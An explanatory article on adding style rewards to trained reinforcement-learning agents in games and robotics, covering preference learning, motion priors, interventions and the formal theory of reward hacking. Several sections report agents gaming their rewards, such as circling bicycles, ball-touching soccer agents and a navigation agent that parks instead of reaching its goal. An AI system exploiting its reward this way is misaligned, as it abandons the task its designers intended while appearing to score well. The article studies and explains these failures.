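# Steering a trained reinforcement-learning agent with style rewards and potential-based reward shaping

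## What does it mean to give a trained agent a style?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour over many attempts to collect more reward. The reward usually specifies what the agent should achieve but little about how, so the agent can succeed at its task in a way the designer dislikes. One remedy is to add a second reward for the manner, or style, of the behaviour. Potential-based reward shaping is one way to add it, with a proof that the best behaviour for the original task remains the best. That guarantee is reassuring but also rather odd, since the designer added the second reward to change the agent's behaviour.

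The standard example comes from video games. *Designer-centered reinforcement learning*, a Microsoft Research blog post about making reinforcement learning usable for game designers, describes an agent that earns reward for getting closer to a goal as quickly as possible. The goal is behind two walls and the shortest path runs right beside them, so the trained agent bumps into the walls and drags along them. The designer would like a more central path, roughly the one a human player would take. The reward doesn't favour that path, because it doesn't penalise scraping the walls and the detour takes longer.

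People can notice differences in style between agents that perform a task equally well. In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) showed judges pairs of videos from a commercial action game, one of a human player and one of an agent crossing the same map, and asked which moved more like a person would in the real world. Two of the agents had learned from a reward for reaching the goal quickly without dying, and they often ran into walls. When comparing either of these agents with the human, the median judge picked out the human 83 percent of the time. A third agent also received small penalties during training for hitting walls, swinging the camera abruptly and dawdling, and the median judge did no better than chance at telling it from the human. All three agents took about 60 steps, or some 12 seconds of play, to reach the goal, so a measure of task performance would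 not have distinguished them. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalties, because the third agent could also make finer turns (it had 14 possible actions, and the others had eight).

Developers complained about control and development time as well as ugly movement. For *It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020) collected over 21 hours of audio from interviews with 17 people who create game agents: seven from big-budget ("AAA") game development, four from independent studios and six from a research lab. Seven of the 17 stressed that designers need control over what an agent does. First experiments with a learning agent took a couple of weeks, and each later iteration took days. Interviewees had also run into reward hacking, where an agent earns high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose, and some wanted agents that a developer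 could adapt after training "instead of retraining from scratch".

Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, but the two main ones make each other worse. In *Acting with Style*, a workshop paper that builds on the interviews, Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin (2021) point out that any change to a reinforcement-learning agent, however small, traditionally means retraining it from scratch, so each style adjustment takes a full training run. The people who decide how a character should move are often not the engineers who write the learning code.

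Training time has since improved more than designers' control over agents. At Electronic Arts, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026, *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning*) cut the time needed to train a goalkeeper's positioning in *EA SPORTS FC 25* from four days to about 12 hours, so a developer can start a run at the end of the day and have a new agent in the morning. They still list designers' control over agents' qualitative behaviour among the requirements that research neglects, and they knew of no work that gives designers an authoring tool for shaping it in a production game.

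### The basic terms

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definitions. A state is the situation the agent is in, for instance its position on a map, and an action is something it can do there. After each action the environment moves to a next state and pays a reward, which may be zero or negative. One run from a starting state to an end is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

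G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the next action, r₁ is the reward for the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's worth by a tenth.

If the rewards are bounded, a discount γ below 1 keeps the sum finite even when an episode could go on forever. It also gives the agent a reason to reach a reward sooner. In Murphy's illustration with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. An agent can therefore learn to rush even though nobody wrote a reward for speed. If γ is 1 and the only reward is for arriving, every route that eventually arrives has the same return, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. If γ is 0, the agent considers only the next reward.

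A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. In most current agents the policy is a neural network, and training consists of changing its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. The Q-value of an action measures how good that action is under a given policy:

Q^π(s, a) = the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards

"Expected" means averaged over whatever is random in the environment or in the policy. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and its Q-values, written Q*, obey a rule known as Bellman's optimality equation. Where the environment contains no chance, the rule reads:

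Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)

The value of an action, Q*, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q* in every state. If two actions tie for the highest Q* in a state, there are several optimal policies, and a designer can choose among them without reducing performance on the task.

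### Two routes to a goal

A small example shows most of the wall-scraping problem. The agent begins at Start and can reach Goal in two steps through Wall, or in three steps through Centre 1 and then Centre 2. In Centre 2 it can also wait, which leaves it where it is. Entering Goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. All other rewards are zero, and γ = 0.9.

On the wall route, the agent receives the reward of 10 on its second action, so the return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. On the central route, it receives the reward on its third action, so the return is 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. An agent that walks to Centre 2 and waits there forever gets a return of 0. We can calculate the Q-values by applying Bellman's equation backwards from Goal.

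| State | Action | Next state | Reward now | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | towards the wall | Wall | 0 | 9 |
| Start | towards the centre | Centre 1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Wall | go on | Goal | 10 | 10 |
| Centre 1 | go on | Centre 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Centre 2 | go on | Goal | 10 | 10 |
| Centre 2 | wait | Centre 2 | 0 | 9 |

In the last row, waiting has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, even though waiting for ever returns 0. Q* assumes the best behaviour after the action in question, which here is to go on to Goal, so a single wait discounts the return by only one step.

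From Start, the wall route returns 9 and the other route returns 8.1, so an agent that has learned the task perfectly always takes the wall route. The returns differ only because of the discount, and with γ = 1 both would be 10.

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) ran a similar test in *Policy Gradient Steering*, using a gridworld with an upper and a lower route. The policy learns only to reach the goal, and the preference for a route is added after training. Before any intervention, their agents took the upper route 43 percent of the time on average, so the split between routes was fairly even. The example here is harder because the task reward counts against the central route, which the designer wants.

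### Task and style

Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, compare a style to an adverb that modifies a verb. A household robot might clean a room quietly because a baby is asleep, or quickly because guests are coming, and in both cases the task is to clean the room. To treat quiet cleaning and quick cleaning as two separate tasks would play down what they have in common, and would also hide the fact that quietness comes in degrees. Their reward has a fixed part for the task and an adjustable part for the styles:

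total reward = task reward + θ₁ × (style reward 1) + θ₂ × (style reward 2) + …

Each weight θ sets how strongly one style counts, and a negative weight discourages that style. *Generating Personas for Games with Multimodal Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) makes the same division. It uses a style reward for how the agent should accomplish an objective, such as by playing aggressively or passively, and combines the two parts in a weighted sum.

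Whether a reward is a style reward seems to depend on what the designer counts as the job, not on any property of the reward itself. Speed is a style for the cleaning robot but nearly the whole task for a racing car. Task and style can also overlap. One of the penalties that Milani and colleagues added was for slow movement, although the original reward already penalized the agent for every step. For an agent that already exists, a workable convention is to call the reward it was originally trained on the task reward, and anything a designer adds afterwards to change its behavior a style reward.

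Following a style often reduces task performance, by amounts that vary widely. In the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, Capobianco and colleagues could make their agent conserve tyres or fuel, which delayed a pit stop by up to 60 percent but added two to three seconds per lap. In *Horizon Forbidden West*, an action game about fighting animal-like machines, requesting hand-to-hand combat could lower the agent's win rate from close to 1.0 to 0.4, depending on the weight given to the style. Requesting electric-shock damage left the win rate at 0.99, but only 41 percent of the agent's damage was of that kind. A high win rate may therefore mean that the style barely affects performance, or that the agent is only partly following it. Capobianco and colleagues let the user choose the balance, which seems right, since no calculation can settle how many lost fights a style is worth.

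### Three meanings of "without retraining"

Developers asked for agents they could adapt without retraining from scratch, and researchers have since produced three quite different approaches that fit that description.

In the original game work, giving a trained agent a style means fine-tuning it. Engineers train an agent on the task, and a designer then adds a style by choosing between clips of its behaviour. Microsoft Research describes the starting point as "an already competent agent", and because that agent can already navigate, each change of style needs much less computation than training a new agent. Fine-tuning is still training, so the agent keeps acting and collecting reward, the learning algorithm keeps changing its weights, and a run can take hours. In the two-route example, fine-tuning would have to change the weights until the policy chose Centre 1 at Start. The Microsoft team's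 use of potential-based reward shaping counts as fine-tuning, since a change to the reward affects an agent only while the agent is learning from it.

In the goalkeeper project, Sestini and colleagues needed two to four hours of fine-tuning to correct an unwanted habit, such as a weakness that players were exploiting to score. A full training run took about 12 hours. They warn that repeated fine-tuning raises the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which an agent loses behaviour it learned earlier. A designer who wants to try several styles in turn on the same agent therefore has reason to keep a copy of the original.

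"Without retraining" can also mean that the weights stay frozen and something outside them alters the agent's decisions as it acts. Poupart and colleagues add a fixed set of numbers to the network's internal signals, and a user can scale these numbers up or down or remove them. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) combines the frozen agent's action probabilities with those of a second model. During use, its method computes no gradients (the quantities a learning algorithm uses to change the weights) and updates nothing. Both methods still need preparation, because Poupart and colleagues need a small batch of scored behaviour and the second model must be trained. In the example of the two routes, such a method would leave the trained network unchanged and influence the choice at Start from outside.

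The third possibility is to train a single agent whose style can be set after training. Capobianco and colleagues feed the style weights θ to the network as part of its input and draw new weights at the start of every training episode, so that the agent learns which behaviour goes with which setting. The user can then choose a style by setting the weights. In *Horizon Forbidden West*, the agent took 3.5 steps on average, less than a second of play, to switch from one weapon style to another. The team also trained a specialist agent for each of five styles. The specialists won slightly more often than the general agent in three styles, but far less often in the other two (0.71 against 0.99 for electric shock, and 0.65 against 0.96 for removing canisters from the enemy). Capobianco and colleagues suggest that practising many styles gives the general agent better internal representations or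 more varied experience.

The styles have to be defined before training. The team wrote 18 style rewards for the game, and each training run took 4.5 million updates. The finished agent coped fairly well with pairs of styles it had almost never practised together. In 15 of 16 combinations of a weapon or trap with a type of ammunition, the requested weapon did the most damage. However, a designer can't request a style outside the original 18 unless a mixture of them produces it. If a finished agent without style controls hugs the wall, the designer can't add those controls without retraining it.

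## How can a designer tell the agent which style is wanted?

Before an agent can learn a style, the designer's idea of it must be turned into a style reward for each step the agent takes. The designer can write a formula for that reward, or supply something easier to produce, such as choices between clips, recordings of movement or corrections, and have a program estimate the reward from those.

### Writing a formula

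If an agent scrapes walls, the obvious formula is a penalty for being near one. In the two-route example, a penalty of 1 for entering Wall would be enough to make the central route better, because it lowers the wall route's return from 9 to 8, just below the central route's 8.1. A formula needs no data, and anyone on the team can read it and see what earns reward.

Real movement is harder to describe with a formula. Microsoft Research wanted an agent to take human-like paths, and reports that penalising it for being close to walls takes a lot of experimenting and still tends to fail, because distance from the walls is only part of what makes a path human-like. It is unclear how to start writing a formula for "stealthy" or "boisterous". Agents in a stealth game might creep along the edges of buildings, which is close to the behaviour the Microsoft team wanted to remove. The designer would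 have to reward closeness to walls in that game and penalise it in the other, and distance alone still wouldn't describe the creeping.

Formulas for a whole body also get long. In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with a reward that covered balance, speed, smoothness and a reference leg movement. To make a two-legged robot goose-step, they added rewards for straight legs (weight 12), lifted calves (8) and kicking feet (6). For jumping, they rewarded height and penalised small hops during the part of the cycle when the robot should be standing. A designer has to anticipate loopholes like these hops or discover them through repeated training runs.

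### Choosing between clips

People can often recognise a style that they can't define, and preference learning makes use of this. The designer watches pairs of short clips of the trained agent and picks the clip in each pair that is closer to the wanted style. A separate neural network, the reward network, gives each step of behaviour a style reward, and training adjusts the network until its rewards agree with the designer's choices. The learning algorithm then fine-tunes the agent on the task reward plus the predicted style reward, and the cycle repeats with new clips of the changed agent.

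The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Here R_A is the sum of the network's rewards over the steps of clip A, and R_B is the same sum for clip B. Suppose clip A shows a central path and gets a total of 2, while clip B shows the agent scraping a wall and gets 1. The model then gives a probability of e²/(e² + e¹), or 0.73, that the designer picks A. The loss, which training reduces, is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the designer picks A and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if the designer picks B. Training makes a larger correction to the two totals when the designer picks B.

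Totals of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, since only the difference matters. When all clips have the same length, the choices can't determine whether an ordinary step should earn +1, 0 or −1. All three values fit the choices equally well, but they affect the agent differently. If its episode ends at the goal, a positive reward on every step can give it a higher total for arriving late.

Aytemiz and colleagues built a prototype of this loop for a simplified 2D version of the task with two walls. The designer sees two paths side by side and clicks left, even or right. A run counted as successful if the agent still reached the goal in an acceptable time and stayed far enough from the nearest wall on average. Microsoft Research reports reaching the wanted behaviour in 50 comparisons, and expects more complex environments and styles to need more. The researchers acted as the designer themselves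 and had not yet run a user study. The experiment shows that the loop works, but not that it can handle a style nobody can write down, since a formula can capture distance from the walls.

Aytemiz and colleagues point out that each preference contains only one bit of information. A choice between two clips can't carry more than that, and a predictable choice carries less. Adding an "even" button raises the maximum to about 1.6 bits. Fifty two-way choices therefore hold at most 50 bits, about as much as six typed characters. That may be enough for "further from the walls", but a subtle style would need more choices or richer input. The team suggests letting designers rank several clips, act out the style themselves or supply videos. Designers could also describe the style in words. In *TacStyle* (2026), a user can tell a robot to close a door "more gently than before", although the robot's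 policy must first learn from demonstrations how styles differ.

The clips also show only what the agent already does, which is a more awkward limit. In the two-route example, both clips of the trained agent would show the wall route, so the designer could only click "even". The designer couldn't choose the central route until the agent happened to take it in a clip.

Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with robot arms in *PrefPI*. In each round, the robot makes a batch of attempts and a user selects the best ones. The method trains the robot's policy, without a reward network, to imitate both the selected attempts and successful attempts in general. It then exaggerates the difference between the two, so the next batch can show more of the preferred style than the best attempts in the last batch. After three rounds and 150 labelled attempts, a real arm raised a cube to 19.8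 cm on the way to a plate, compared with 10.7 cm before.

The method worked poorly when the first attempts were nearly identical. In one simulated task, the initial detours varied by only about 1 percent, and aggressive steering reduced the success rate to roughly 30 percent. A rival method that does fit a reward network achieved both a larger detour and a higher success rate on that task, but did worse on the other two. To test the effect of variety, Rho and colleagues trained two policies on demonstrations of carrying a bowl at an average height of 15 cm. The policy whose demonstrations ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm could be steered up to about 24 cm and still succeeded more than 85 percent of the time. The one whose demonstrations ranged from 14 to 16 cm reached about 20 cm and succeeded only about half the time. A team that expects to adjust an agent by preferences later therefore has a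 reason to keep some variety in its behavior during training.

### Adding a style to a learned task reward

In the Microsoft prototype, the task reward is separate from the style network, so a badly fitted style network can't alter the task reward. Some robots, however, get their task reward from a network that engineers fitted to earlier comparisons. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) found in *FLoRA* that training this network further on new comparisons about style can ruin what it learned about the task, which they call catastrophic reward forgetting.

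In one example, a simulated robot arm closes a drawer. After the reward network had learned the task, it received 200 comparisons that favoured closing the drawer from the right. Those comparisons covered a small part of what the arm could do and did not force the network to keep its other scores correct, so it ended up giving high rewards only in a narrow range of situations. An agent trained on those rewards learns to avoid the left side, but it may push the table instead of the drawer.

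FLoRA freezes the original reward network and trains a small correction. Each layer of such a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W, and FLoRA replaces W with

W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W contains 65,536 numbers. If B is 16 columns wide and A is 16 rows high, they contain 8,192 numbers between them, an eighth as many. B starts at zero, so adaptation begins from exactly the original reward. With fewer adjustable numbers, the network is less likely to fit the quirks of a few comparisons, and anyone who removes BA gets the original reward back.

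Marta and colleagues tested this on six simulated tasks, each with two amounts of feedback between 20 and 400 comparisons. FLoRA's agents earned a higher average task return than agents from ordinary fine-tuning in all 12 cases. In a button-pressing task with 200 comparisons, FLoRA's agents earned 1,044 and the others 210. FLoRA's style return was higher in eight cases and lower in four. In the drawer task with 200 comparisons, its agents kept more of their task performance but learned much less of the style, with a style return of −94 against −18 for ordinary fine-tuning. With 400 comparisons they did better on both, so a small correction can apparently be too cautious when feedback is scarce.

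The team also tested two real robots. Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, had learned to follow a person, and the team used 100 new comparisons to express a preference for following from one particular side. A Franka robot arm had learned to close a drawer, and the team used 200 comparisons to express a preference for closing it slowly. SURF, one of the competing methods, creates extra training data by labelling pairs of clips itself when it can confidently predict the answer.

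| Measure | FLoRA | SURF | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot: reached the right position | 65% | 75% | 10% |
| Spot: near collisions | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Franka: distance the drawer moved | 2.58 cm | 1.40 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Franka: average speed | 0.018 m/s | 0.029 m/s | 0.023 m/s |

These averages come from 20 trials per method for Spot and six for the arm. No method closed the drawer fully, because the spring in the real drawer behaved differently from the simulated one.

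In all these experiments, a program answered the comparisons using a formula for the style. The simulations included about 10 percent wrong answers to imitate human error. The researchers saw no difference when they answered the robot questions themselves, but those styles, such as "slowly", could still be written as formulas. It is unclear whether a hundred choices would be enough for a style that is hard to write as a formula, such as "stealthily".

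### Learning from recorded movement

"Stealthy" becomes much easier if someone can act it out. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, introduced adversarial motion priors, which derive a style reward from recorded clips. They trained a network called a discriminator to tell recorded movement from a simulated character's own. It receives two successive moments of movement, described by things like joint rotations, speeds and the positions of hands and feet. Training pushes its output D towards 1 for recordings and −1 for the character. The style reward is

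style reward = max(0, 1 − ¼(D − 1)²)

The reward is 1 when the discriminator classifies the movement as a recording (D = 1), 0.75 when it is undecided (D = 0), and 0 when it classifies the movement as clearly the character's own (D = −1). The discriminator and the character train at the same time, so the discriminator has to detect subtler differences as the character improves.

Three clips of one actor, about 136 seconds in total, were enough for a character to move stealthily while it followed a requested direction. One 18-second clip was enough for another to shamble like a zombie. The clips needed no labels and didn't have to show the task. With equal weights on task and style, the stealthy character scored 0.89 and the zombie 0.94 on a task scale from 0 to 1.

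The recordings also restrict what the character can do. When Peng and colleagues set target speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second, a character trained on clips of walking, jogging and running scored 0.90. One trained only on walking clips never ran and scored 0.46. A policy trained on a large, varied collection may copy only a few of the clips, a failure known as mode collapse. When the discriminator's inputs did not include speeds, a character that was supposed to roll tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground.

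Robotics researchers still use the method. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) uses 127 walking clips and gives the task reward a weight of 0.9 and the style reward a weight of 0.1. *DAMP* (2026) also trains a walking humanoid on a weighted sum of the two rewards.

Others have found reasons to limit or change the discriminator. Wu and colleagues use one for walking, goose-stepping and climbing stairs, but not for running and jumping, where they argue that the available recordings would limit the robot's performance. This is plausible, but their training curves don't isolate the discriminator's effect, because they compare goose-stepping with a discriminator to jumping without one. *ADP* (2026) notes that most discriminators score how a movement looks, while recovering from a push also depends on momentum and contact with the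 ground.

Another drawback is that engineers must train a new discriminator with every policy and need the whole set of recordings each time. Newer methods train a model of natural movement once and then freeze it. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) describes one such method, which Mu and colleagues published in 2025. It adds noise to the agent's movement and has the frozen model estimate what the noise was. The model estimates the noise well when the movement resembles its training data, so the agent gets a high style reward when the error is small.

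A movement can look natural but come at the wrong moment, like a well-formed tennis swing that misses the ball. *FMP* (Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives its frozen model information about the task, including where the ball should go and how long remains until contact. The model adds some noise to the last 0.2 seconds of the robot's movement, then reconstructs a similar movement that is more natural and suits the situation. The robot earns reward for staying close to this reconstruction. One policy learned both forehand and backhand strokes this way and used them on a real humanoid robot. Policies trained with the task reward alone, or with a model that lacked the task information, didn't learn both strokes.

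The style reward has to stay in place for as long as the agent trains, because fine-tuning on the task reward alone will probably remove some of the style. *HuMBLE* (2026) describes "style collapse", in which a policy that has learned natural movement loses it during fine-tuning on speed commands. Its remedy is to keep rewarding imitation of the recordings in some of the training environments.

### Taking over the controls

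A designer can also watch the trained agent and take over whenever it does something unwanted. In the two-route example, the designer could steer the agent from Start to Centre 1, which introduces a route that never appears in the agent's own clips. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MEREQ*, developed a way to infer a style reward from such interventions. They assume that the person's preferences add something to the reward the agent already learned from:

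person's reward = task reward + θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + …

Each feature f measures a property of the behaviour, such as being in the right-hand lane, and each θ is the weight of one feature. The method compares the features during the person's interventions with those the current policy produces in a simulator. If the person spends more time in the right-hand lane than the policy does, the method raises that feature's weight. The policy then trains with the new weights, and the process repeats until the two sets of features roughly match. The method also treats the early part of each stretch without an intervention as approval, which provides more data without extra effort.

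The designer doesn't need to know the original task reward, which helps when the agent's reward code has been lost. The method instead uses the trained agent's action probabilities, assuming that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its Q-value. This assumption won't hold for every agent.

In a driving simulator, the original agent had learned to go fast and avoid collisions, and a person kept steering it into the right-hand lane. Chen and colleagues counted the time steps of human control needed before the person intervened less than 5 percent of the time. Their method needed 654, while a version that started from the same agent but tried to infer the person's entire reward needed 1,270. On a real robot arm that had to push a wine bottle near the bottle's base, their method needed 423 and the other needed 564. Each method had only three trials, but experiments with simulated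 experts ranked the methods the same way.

The main weakness is that someone has to choose the features beforehand. In the driving test, the right-hand lane was already on the list, so the interventions only had to establish how much it mattered. For "stealthy", the designer would have to list the features that make behavior stealthy, which is what made the formula so hard to write. The method also requires a simulator and a person who can control the agent well enough to demonstrate better behavior.

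### Choosing a method

| Method | What the designer supplies | Styles it can express | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Reward terms and their weights | Anything the designer can measure | The formula omits part of the style or leaves a loophole |
| Comparisons | Tens to hundreds of choices | Anything visible in the agent's clips | The wanted behaviour never appears, or the reward network overfits |
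| Recorded movement | One clip to more than a hundred | Body movement that someone can perform or animate | The agent copies too few of the clips, or moves well at the wrong time |
| Interventions | Hundreds of time steps of control | Mixtures of features chosen in advance | The feature that matters is not on the list |

A formula is the sensible first attempt for an agent that scrapes walls, since distance from a wall is easy to measure. Recordings look best for a character with a human-like body, because a few clips have already been enough to train stealthy movement. Comparisons should be most useful when a designer has no recordings and can't describe what makes up the style. But that case has the least evidence, because the experiments with FLoRA and the Microsoft prototype both used styles that a formula could score.

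## Why does simply adding a style reward go wrong?

Once a designer has a style reward, the usual next step is a weighted sum like the one Capobianco and colleagues use, here with a single style and a weight b:

total reward = task reward + b × style reward

The agent then trains on the total. In the two-route example, suppose the style reward is 1 every time the agent arrives in a central state, and that waiting in Centre 2 counts as arriving there again. The wall route passes through no central state, so it still returns 9. The central route earns an extra b on the first action and a discounted 0.9b on the second, so it returns 8.1 + 1.9b. An agent that walks to Centre 2 and waits there forever never reaches Goal, but it earns b at every step, so its return is b × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10b.

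| Weight b | Wall route | Central route | Waiting forever | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8.1 | 0 | Wall route |
| 0.3 | 9 | 8.67 | 3 | Wall route |
| 0.7 | 9 | 9.43 | 7 | Central route |
| 1.2 | 9 | 10.38 | 12 | Waiting forever |

The central route becomes better than the wall route when 1.9b exceeds 0.9, at b ≈ 0.47. Below that weight, the best behaviour doesn't change. The other threshold is at b = 1. In Centre 2, going straight on to Goal is worth 10, while waiting one step first is worth b + 9, so each wait adds b to the return and subtracts 1. If b is above 1, waiting increases the return by the same amount at every step.

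The useful weights therefore lie between about 0.47 and 1. Choosing a weight below this range only wastes a training run, but raising b from 0.95 to 1.05 in the hope of slightly more style produces an agent that never finishes the task.

The window also depends on the details of the task. If Goal were worth 20, both edges would double and a weight of 0.7 would not change the agent's behaviour. If Goal were worth 10 but γ were 0.99, the window would run from about 0.05 to 0.1, and a weight of 0.7 would make the agent wait forever. With γ = 1 and no time limit, waiting doesn't reduce the return from Goal, so no positive weight works. In a real game, the designer doesn't know the return of each route or which other behaviours the agent might discover, so they have to look for the window by trial and error.

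### Rewards that an agent can collect again and again

Waiting in Centre 2 is the simplest case of a loop, a sequence of actions that brings the agent back to where it was. If going through the loop once earns more style reward than the agent loses through the delay, the agent does best to keep repeating it.

The best-known loop comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning reward when it headed towards the goal and losing none when it headed away.

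In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem with a row of positions and a goal at the right-hand end. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step to the right. A step right now gives 2 and a step left gives −1, so the agent gains 1 by going right and back. Rewards aren't discounted, so making another round trip first is always better than going straight to the goal, even though the goal gives 100.

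A loop can take a while to appear in training, so an early test can make a reward look better than it is. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) recreates the bicycle problem on a 20 × 20 grid, with the agent starting in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right. It adds a reward of 1 for every move right or down. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent took longer to reach the goal as training went on, because it had found a loop.

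Adding a style reward in the same way did less harm on the second task, balancing a pole on a cart. The agent earned extra reward for pushing the cart in the direction the pole leaned, and the episode ended if the pole fell. The agent could probably keep collecting the bonus only by doing the task, and a repeatable reward is most dangerous when the agent can earn it without doing the task.

Adding a style reward can go wrong in robot soccer. A team might add a reward for getting the ball, since an agent that never has the ball can't score. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024), a set of lecture notes, describes how the agent then "vibrates", touching the ball continually and never trying to score, because the rewards for touching add up to more than the reward for a goal. The notes also give a slightly different version of the bicycle story, in which the agent gets a bonus for balancing and riding in circles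 can be optimal if turning towards the goal risks a fall.

The soccer and bicycle rewards were meant to help with the task. A style reward has even less to do with finishing it, and Microsoft Research ran into the same problem when it first fine-tuned its navigation agent to keep away from walls. With too much weight on the style reward, the agent moved to the point farthest from the walls and stayed there instead of going to the goal, which is equivalent to waiting in Centre 2.

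Penalties can also go wrong, although an agent can't accumulate reward from them as it can from bonuses. In the two-route example, no penalty for entering Wall is too large, because the central route avoids it completely. Real walls are harder to avoid. If every path to a goal passes fairly close to a wall, a large enough penalty for being close to walls outweighs the reward for reaching the goal, and the agent does best to stay away from it.

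Engineers still deal with such problems by hand. In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026), a soccer robot earns reward for getting closer to the ball and loses reward for moving away, so going back and forth gains it little or nothing. Because good dribbling also sends the ball away from the robot, the engineers suppress this term when the ball is advancing towards the goal. *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025) describes a cap of 6.0 on the reward for the ball's speed towards the goal, which stops the robot from exploiting that reward with excessively fast shots. An agent can still collect a capped reward many times, since the cap only limits how much it earns in one step.

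In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known "bugs" of this sort to the form of the added reward. If they are right, changing that form might fix the problem, as might choosing a better weight.

### When can two rewards conflict?

"Reward hacking" was an informal term until Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it a formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

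J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two rewards are hackable if switching from some policy π′ to another policy π raises the return under the second reward and lowers it under the first. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and an agent that improves on one can never get worse on the other.

In the two-route example, let J₁ be the return under the task reward and J₂ the return under the total reward. An agent that never acts at random has three possible behaviours, shown in the columns of the table above. With b = 0.3, J₁ and J₂ rank these behaviours in the same order (wall, centre, waiting), so the rewards are unhackable relative to those three. With b = 1.2, J₂ reverses the order, so the rewards are hackable and the agent abandons its task.

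But the rewards are also hackable with b = 0.7, because the central route now has the higher total and still has the lower task return, even though this is the change the designer wanted. The definition covers any disagreement between the two rewards, whatever its size, so a successful change of style that loses 0.9 of task return counts as a conflict in the same way as an abandoned task that loses all 9.

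The result is even stricter when the agent can act at random. Suppose an agent takes the wall route 92 percent of the time and otherwise goes to Centre 2 and waits forever. Its task return is 0.92 × 9 = 8.28, which is higher than the central route's 8.1. With b = 0.3, its total return is 8.28 + 0.08 × 3 = 8.52, which is lower than the central route's 8.67. So even a weight too small to change the best behaviour makes the two rewards hackable.

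Skalse and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Two reward functions are unhackable over the set of all policies, including random ones, only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a return is a weighted sum of how often the agent does each thing, with later occasions discounted. In the example, the total return is the task return plus b times the discounted number of arrivals in central states, which is 1.9 for the central route and 10 for waiting. Random policies let the agent adjust these counts slightly in any direction the environment allows. Except in those two cases, some small adjustment will raise one return and lower the other.

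Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, a 2025 paper that treats it as the canonical definition, repeats the point. The definition applies in both directions, so it also counts policies with a low total and a high task return, which training on the total is unlikely to find. Hackable rewards also don't always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which training on a flawed reward led to hacking in five of nine settings.

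The theorem rules out a style reward that matters and yet can never conflict with the task. It leaves open the weaker goal of keeping the task's best policy optimal after the style reward is added.

### Reward terms written by language models

The early cases are anecdotes about one reward each. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran something closer to a controlled test in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. They had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read a task description and write a program that added rewards to the task's original reward. An agent then learned from the combined reward using PPO, a standard learning algorithm. They tried this in 13 environments (nine grid worlds and four simulated robots), mostly with 10 runs per condition. The added rewards were meant to make the tasks easier to learn, not to change the agent's style, but an agent can exploit a repeatable bonus whatever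 its purpose.

In one grid world, DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. It succeeded in 2.3 percent of episodes with the original reward alone and in 58.3 percent with the model's first attempt at writing rewards. When the model could revise its program up to three times, after seeing the results of short training runs and warnings about likely faults, the success rate rose to 97.6 percent. It was 100 percent with rewards written by people.

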